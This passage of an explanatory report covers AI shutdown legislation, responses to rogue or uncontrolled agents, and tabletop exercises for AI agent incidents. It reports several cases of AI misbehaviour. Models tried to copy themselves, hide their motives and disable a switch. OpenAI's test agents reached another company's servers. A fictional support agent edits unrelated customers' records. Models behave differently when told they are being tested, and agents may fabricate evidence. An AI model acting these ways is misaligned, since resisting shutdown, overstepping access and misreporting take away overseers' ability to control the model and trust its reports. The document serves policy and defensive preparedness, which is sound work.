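The *AI Kill Switch Act* has the most detailed shutdown procedure. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. It would require large providers to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access and suspend particular accounts. After an incident, the homeland security secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and could then order a proportionate response. The provider would have to comply as soon as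 practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, warn its users and confirm that it had complied. Disobeying could cost it up to $20 million a day.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to keep the model off in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before the company had an answer. Its next step would be a federal appeals court.

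The bill might not have covered the incident that drew attention to it. It excludes events during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. A government lawyer could argue that the test effectively ended when the agents reached another company's servers. The bill also applies only to companies that offer a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so an unreleased research model might not be covered. The text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, which may explain the gap.

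In other respects, the bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is very broad. It includes a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, so an agent that ignored its instructions and reorganised a customer's files might qualify. The Safety Report's definition of loss of control is far narrower. The bill's requirement that an order be proportionate should prevent a secretary from shutting down a national service over such an incident, but a court might not be able to enforce that requirement for some time.

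A shutdown order also works only if someone has the technical ability to carry it out. Semafor notes that models have been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. A company may also not know everything it has running, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026.

### Deciding beforehand, and the fear of abuse

The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down dangerous models. The case for settling this in advance is mostly practical, because people who aren't sure they're allowed to act during an incident will wait or ask somebody else while the agent keeps running. The warning about the Medicare break-in was slow to reach Australia's national cyber officials even though nobody disputed their powers.

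Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told Axios that a temporary pause by one company would not be enough, and that governments need to stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems. This goes much further than giving someone emergency power over agents, and people can reject it while still wanting someone with that power to be reachable at night.

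Opponents have good reason to worry about how governments would use such a power. In January 2011 Egypt's government ordered internet providers to disconnect during mass protests, and most of the country's networks went offline within about an hour. The shutdown lasted five days, and the OECD estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Governments usually cited public safety or exam cheating, and they could also use an AI emergency as a pretext. Officials with power over AI companies could also punish a company they disliked or shut down a model whose answers embarrassed them.

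AI companies have an interest in keeping government powers over them weak. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would make it legally harder to block a dangerous release than it is now. Hashim favours strict regulation, but his criticism is a reason to ask which companies wrote any limits on those powers that end up in law.

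An official who can disconnect a region could do far more harm by abusing that power than one who can only suspend an account for a day. It therefore seems reasonable to give people who can act within minutes advance authority for small, reversible measures, while keeping wide measures slow and requiring several officials to agree to them. Orders could expire after a day or two unless someone renewed them and published reasons, which the Kill Switch Act does not require. Clear authority might also prevent some unnecessary shutdowns, like those at British hospital trusts during WannaCry.

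### Models that no provider controls

Nearly all these powers depend on finding a company to receive the order. If an agent runs on a downloaded open-weight model or a stolen copy, there may be no such company, and the daily fines in the Kill Switch Act would have no obvious target.

Responders could still act against the machines that agents run on. An owner who learns about a copy can disconnect the machine. Many people rent the hardware they use to run large models, so a hosting company may be able to suspend the account. Internet providers can block specific addresses. In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany used court warrants and similar powers to take down the domains and virtual servers behind four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported. The same approach could disable an agent's rented servers, one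 jurisdiction at a time. It would be slow if the copies were spread widely, and almost useless if a government refused to help.

The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers an extreme case in which an AI system has spread around the world and threatens human survival or the continuity of government. It examines three options that one country might try at short notice: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI sent to fight the rogue system.

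None of the options looked reliable. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), the paper found large uncertainties, severe damage to bystanders and major practical barriers. Shutting down the whole internet appeared nearly impossible, partly because no single person or country controls it. The paper is preliminary, and nobody can test its conclusions on a real case. But the damage to hospitals, food supplies and emergency services would be far more certain than the benefit, so a leader would have to be very confident that the threat was real and that no smaller measure would work.

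## How is the exercise format being adapted to AI agents?

The authority to shut an agent down is worth rehearsing with the rest of a response plan, but most organisations still seem to practise for older kinds of incident. In *Thought for the week* (Hengesbaugh, 2026), a lawyer who leads Baker McKenzie's data and cyber practice writes that many organisations have tested their plans against ransomware and data theft, but few have updated them for AI. He cites no survey, so this is an impression, though he is well placed to form one. Consultancies, training companies, think tanks and armed forces have begun to publish exercises about AI agents. Most of these exercises keep the familiar scenario, injects and questions, but change the problems players face.

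### Twelve clients and a crowd of unknown agents

*The Edits Nobody Approved* (2026), by the consultancy Synergetic Solutions, is one of the more detailed public scripts. It is partly an advertisement, because the firm sells facilitated exercises.

Copperleaf Digital, a fictional agency with 22 staff, runs websites for 12 clients on one shared platform. Every site has a citation tool, which fetches the title and a short summary of any page a contributor links to, and a scratchpad where contributors leave notes for one another. The agency's response plan names one person who can decide to take down a shared feature, a contractor who works there two days a week.

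The players take the roles of the founder, the head of delivery, the platform engineer and the person responsible for client relations. On a Wednesday morning, the engineer gets an alert that outgoing traffic on a trade association's site is four times its usual level. The alert goes off about once a month, usually because of a newsletter, so the engineer writes "bots again" in a chat channel and returns to other work. The players then receive seven injects.

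| Minutes after the alert | What the players learn | What the facilitator asks | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A rival may be copying the client's site, and the engineer has drafted a block | Who approves a change affecting all 12 clients, and what should staff save first? | Authority and evidence |
| 45 | The block works for 11 minutes, then the traffic returns in disguise | What was the theory about the rival based on? | Checking an explanation before acting on it |
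| 70 | An account nobody remembers approving has changed a second client's citation tool | Should staff reverse the change now or study it? | Containment against investigation |
| 85 | The contractor is unavailable and the founder's phone is off | Who else can switch the tool off for every client? | Deputies |
| 100 | Notes resembling a to-do list have filled a third client's scratchpad, and a volunteer has asked about them publicly | Is this the same incident, and should staff delete the notes? | Scope and public communication |
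| 130 | The tool has made thousands of requests, a few of them to addresses inside Copperleaf's own network | What does the team know, and what is it guessing? | Separating facts from guesses |
| 160 | A client wants a yes or no on whether its members' data got out | What does the founder write today, and do the other clients hear before they ask? | Honest notification |

Most of these questions would also suit an intrusion by people. The agents matter mainly because they change their behaviour soon after the block, leave working notes in a shared space as OpenAI's agents did, and never ask for anything. The engineer can't tell whether the requests come from one operator, several, or software that nobody is steering. The injects never reveal which, so the players must make every decision without attribution.

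The last inject is probably the best. The log shows that the citation tool twice fetched something from the address that serves the client's member directory, but not what came back. The client's director wants a yes-or-no answer before a board meeting the next morning. The team can't honestly give one, so the founder is under pressure to claim more than the team knows.

### An agent the company owns

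In Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), published six weeks later, the agent belongs to the players' own company, Ferncliff Bookings, which sells reservation software to hotels. The agent, Harbor, answers support tickets. Overnight, it has edited the records of 19 customers in response to a ticket from a twentieth. Unlike Copperleaf's staff, who could not stop their visitors at the source, the players can stop Harbor at once, so the facilitator asks what would break for customers if they did.

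The players then consider several explanations, including that the ticket's wording misled the agent or that an update to its model the previous evening changed its behaviour. An hour into the exercise, they learn from another log that somebody used Harbor's credential from an outside address, almost 90 minutes before the ticket existed, and exported every hotel's guest records. The injects do not establish whether the export and the changed bookings have the same cause, so the players cannot say whether this was a control incident as the US agencies define it.

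The script includes a rubric of plain questions for judging the team, such as whether it preserved the logs before doing anything that would alter them and whether it kept a current list of what was known, suspected and unknown. An observer can answer these with a yes or no. Synergetic Solutions calls the rubric generic, and most of it would work equally well for a ransomware exercise.

### A shorter clock, an adapting opponent and an uncertain cause

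The fictional incidents in both scripts last less than three hours. Copperleaf's seven injects arrive over 160 minutes and Ferncliff's seven over 90 minutes, while CISA's ransomware kit spreads its events over eleven days. One reason for the shorter timeline is the speed of agents. Based on research by MIT and two security companies, SANS estimates that AI attacks gain higher privileges and move between machines about 47 times as fast as human benchmarks. At that rate, work that takes a person eight hours would take an agent about ten minutes.

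Agents can't fully explain the short timelines, because Synergetic Solutions' *Hijinks on the VPN* (2026), an ordinary ransomware scenario, also covers only three hours. A scenario that moves quickly from the first minute can also omit the part of an attack that is hardest to notice. In the July attack on Hugging Face, according to SANS, that part was three days of quiet probing before the attack sped up.

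A second change is an opponent that adapts to the defence. In the US Army's April 2026 exercise, the attacker used AI to launch continuous, changing attacks faster than human defenders could respond (U.S. Army, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, 2026). The Copperleaf script fixes the adaptation in advance. The block goes live before the second inject even if the players have just decided against it, and the traffic always returns 11 minutes later. This shows players that one block may not be enough, but they can't find out whether a different response would have worked better.

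There is a more specific reason to leave the cause uncertain in an exercise. In comments published by SANS, a co-author of a post-mortem on the Hugging Face intrusion warns that an agent may unintentionally fabricate large amounts of evidence. The co-author thinks it is better to rebuild machines from known-good copies than to reconstruct an attack path that the agent may have partly made up. This is sensible advice for restoring service, but a company would still need the reconstruction to tell a client whose data had been exposed.

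### Nine questions from the July incident

Hugging Face briefed 650 security chiefs on the intrusion, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Four AI Agent Incidents Inspire Action Plan to Prepare for Autonomous Attacks*. More than 50 security leaders then contributed to the post-mortem, which the Cloud Security Alliance announced in *CSA CISO Community Releases Emergency Guidance* (2026). SANS drew nine readiness questions from the failures and near misses that Hugging Face described.

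| Subject | What SANS asks |
|---|---|
| Detection | If a slow attack by several routes began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, would anyone get a page within the hour? |
| Investigation | How quickly could the team build one reliable timeline from a weekend that produced more evidence than it usually reviews in a quarter? |
| Identity | What has a randomly chosen service account done in the past 90 days, and what can it reach? |
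| Credentials | How long would it take to replace every credential, and when did staff last do it for real? |
| Model access | If the model provider refused the evidence, could the team switch to a model it controls? |
| Agent privilege | What limits the organisation's own agents, and do those limits work? |
| Integrity | Could the organisation prove that nobody had tampered with its files? |
| Suppliers | Does the plan cover a supplier's internal test that breaks in? |
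| Exercises | Has the team rehearsed two or more serious incidents in the same week? |

SANS thinks staff can time each answer. Timing works well for the first four questions but less well for those about the limits on agents or the proof that files are intact. The questions also come largely from one incident, and SANS sells courses matched to them. SANS found that Hugging Face had mostly followed the standard playbook, only faster and on a larger scale.

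The question about refusals came directly from Hugging Face's trouble with commercial models. SANS adds that the fallback could be unsafe too, so an organisation should check it for hidden behaviour before relying on it. Hugging Face acknowledged that it had not checked its own. Neither of the Synergetic Solutions scripts has an inject where a defensive AI tool fails or refuses to help.

Ordinary cyber training already includes exercises with several incidents at once. In *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (2026), teams had to prioritise and resolve simultaneous incidents in about 90 minutes. Simultaneous incidents belong in an agent exercise because agents can follow many routes in parallel. Copperleaf's staff face a related problem when they must decide whether the traffic, the changed settings and the strange notes are one incident or two.

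An organisation may also be the victim of one incident and the source of another. Gadi Evron, who led the post-mortem, said that "considering ourselves as the potential attacker has implications all on their own", quoted in Piracy Monitor's *First publicly documented fully autonomous attack by an AI model*. Ferncliff has both roles in a single morning, because its agent has altered other companies' bookings and an outsider appears to have used the agent's credential to copy Ferncliff's data. The rubric therefore includes a question on whether the team checked its supplier agreements "in both directions".

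### AI models as opponents

Some organisers now have a model play the attacker. On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, did this in a Taiwan crisis exercise for members of Congress. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent playing Beijing had learned from Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets and won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

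The agent began by attacking West Coast ports. When the lawmakers protected the main transport hubs, it also attacked logistics software and the companies that run it. In the third move, it attacked AI-based logistics tools that the lawmakers had left undefended. CSIS thinks the adaptive agent made the game more realistic. The agent certainly made the game less predictable than a fixed script would have, but CSIS doesn't compare it with a human opponent, who might have noticed the same gaps.

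*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) gives a more careful assessment. In November 2025, a research institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model, play Russia against 15 NATO military representatives in a crisis near Svalbard. The participants and four outside specialists on Russia then judged its moves. The model kept up coherent pressure over several turns and created dilemmas that divided the allies. For example, when Norway tried to inspect a drilling platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN and staged media footage.

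The specialists found the model too rational, with little of the volatility they associated with Russia's leadership. Wolfe attributes this partly to the instructions, which penalised escalation. The model also made factual errors, such as offering Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas that Poland doesn't buy and citing a maritime treaty as the basis for a kind of safety zone that the treaty doesn't provide for. Wolfe concludes that it is inherently hard to check whether such an opponent's behaviour is accurate.

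Other models have erred towards aggression. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and easily swayed by how the scenario was framed. In Payne's own simulations, models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games, according to *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026). A model's caution or aggression may therefore depend heavily on how the organisers set up the game.

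Panda and Reddie object that games between models produce data about models, not about the people who would make the decisions. This is a strong objection to replacing the responders with models, but a weaker one to having a model play the attacker, because the attacker in a real agent incident would also be a model.

A model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), 20 models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios. Telling the models in one added sentence that they were being "tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. Chupilkin doesn't treat this as proof of deception, but an agent that shows restraint in an exercise could still act differently on a real network, where it also has to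 carry out its moves instead of describing them.

### AI models as players and assistants

Models can also play the responders. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024), one model completed a tabletop exercise about an AI incident in less than a minute, while a small human group might need 20 minutes or more. The paper's software, Snow Globe, lets a person or a model fill any role, including the moderator's.

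Because the games are quick, organisers can repeat them with small changes. Hogan and Brennen ran a fictional border crisis 20 times for each of three pairs of leaders. Armed conflict broke out once when both leaders were told to avoid war, four times when one was willing to fight, and 14 times when both were. The difference between one and four could easily be chance, but 14 is hard to explain that way, which shows that the instructions affected the models' play. These counts don't measure how often real leaders would fight, and Hogan and Brennen warn against relying on the raw probabilities.

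In earlier work described in *AgentBnB* (Anwar and Liu, 2025), teams made up entirely of AI agents uncovered the full chain of an attack in at most 36% of cyber games. The models were older than those of 2026, so this result is a poor guide to current ability. *Multi-Agent Collaboration in Incident Response with Large Language Models* (2024) acknowledges that the underlying card game leaves out the scale of real networks and the communication between departments that tabletop exercises are largely meant to test.

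Anwar and Liu also put one person in a team with AI colleagues. Their four student volunteers said they were more likely to practise with this version than with the cards alone. All four answered every question correctly on a three-question quiz, but they weren't tested beforehand, so the pilot can't show that anyone learned anything.

Panda and Reddie would rather use models to write injects, prepare answers to players' questions and look for patterns in the notes afterwards. This seems safer, since people can check the material before it affects anyone. However, *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) still lists generating injects as future work, and suggests using small models that run locally so that organisations don't have to send sensitive details to another company.

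### Who is missing from the table

The US Army's exercise brought together 14 executives from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to identify existing AI tools that could help the Army's defenders. The competing companies were therefore all on the same side. The Army's account includes no turn in which one company's agents had escaped and the others had to decide what to share or shut down.

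The two Synergetic Solutions scripts include roles only for the affected company's staff. Copperleaf's players can call their cloud provider, and Ferncliff's can call the company that supplies Harbor's model, but nobody plays either supplier. The players therefore can't find out whether anyone would answer, or what the supplier's lawyers would let it disclose.

Joint exercises between governments are also limited. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* lists information sharing with international participants among its objectives, but its exercises mainly treated AI systems as targets. In the CSIS and George Mason games, a model played the rival government, so the games can't show whether officials in Beijing or Moscow would believe a warning that an American agent had escaped. CSIS wants future exercises to vary how much warning the players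 get and how far private companies cooperate.
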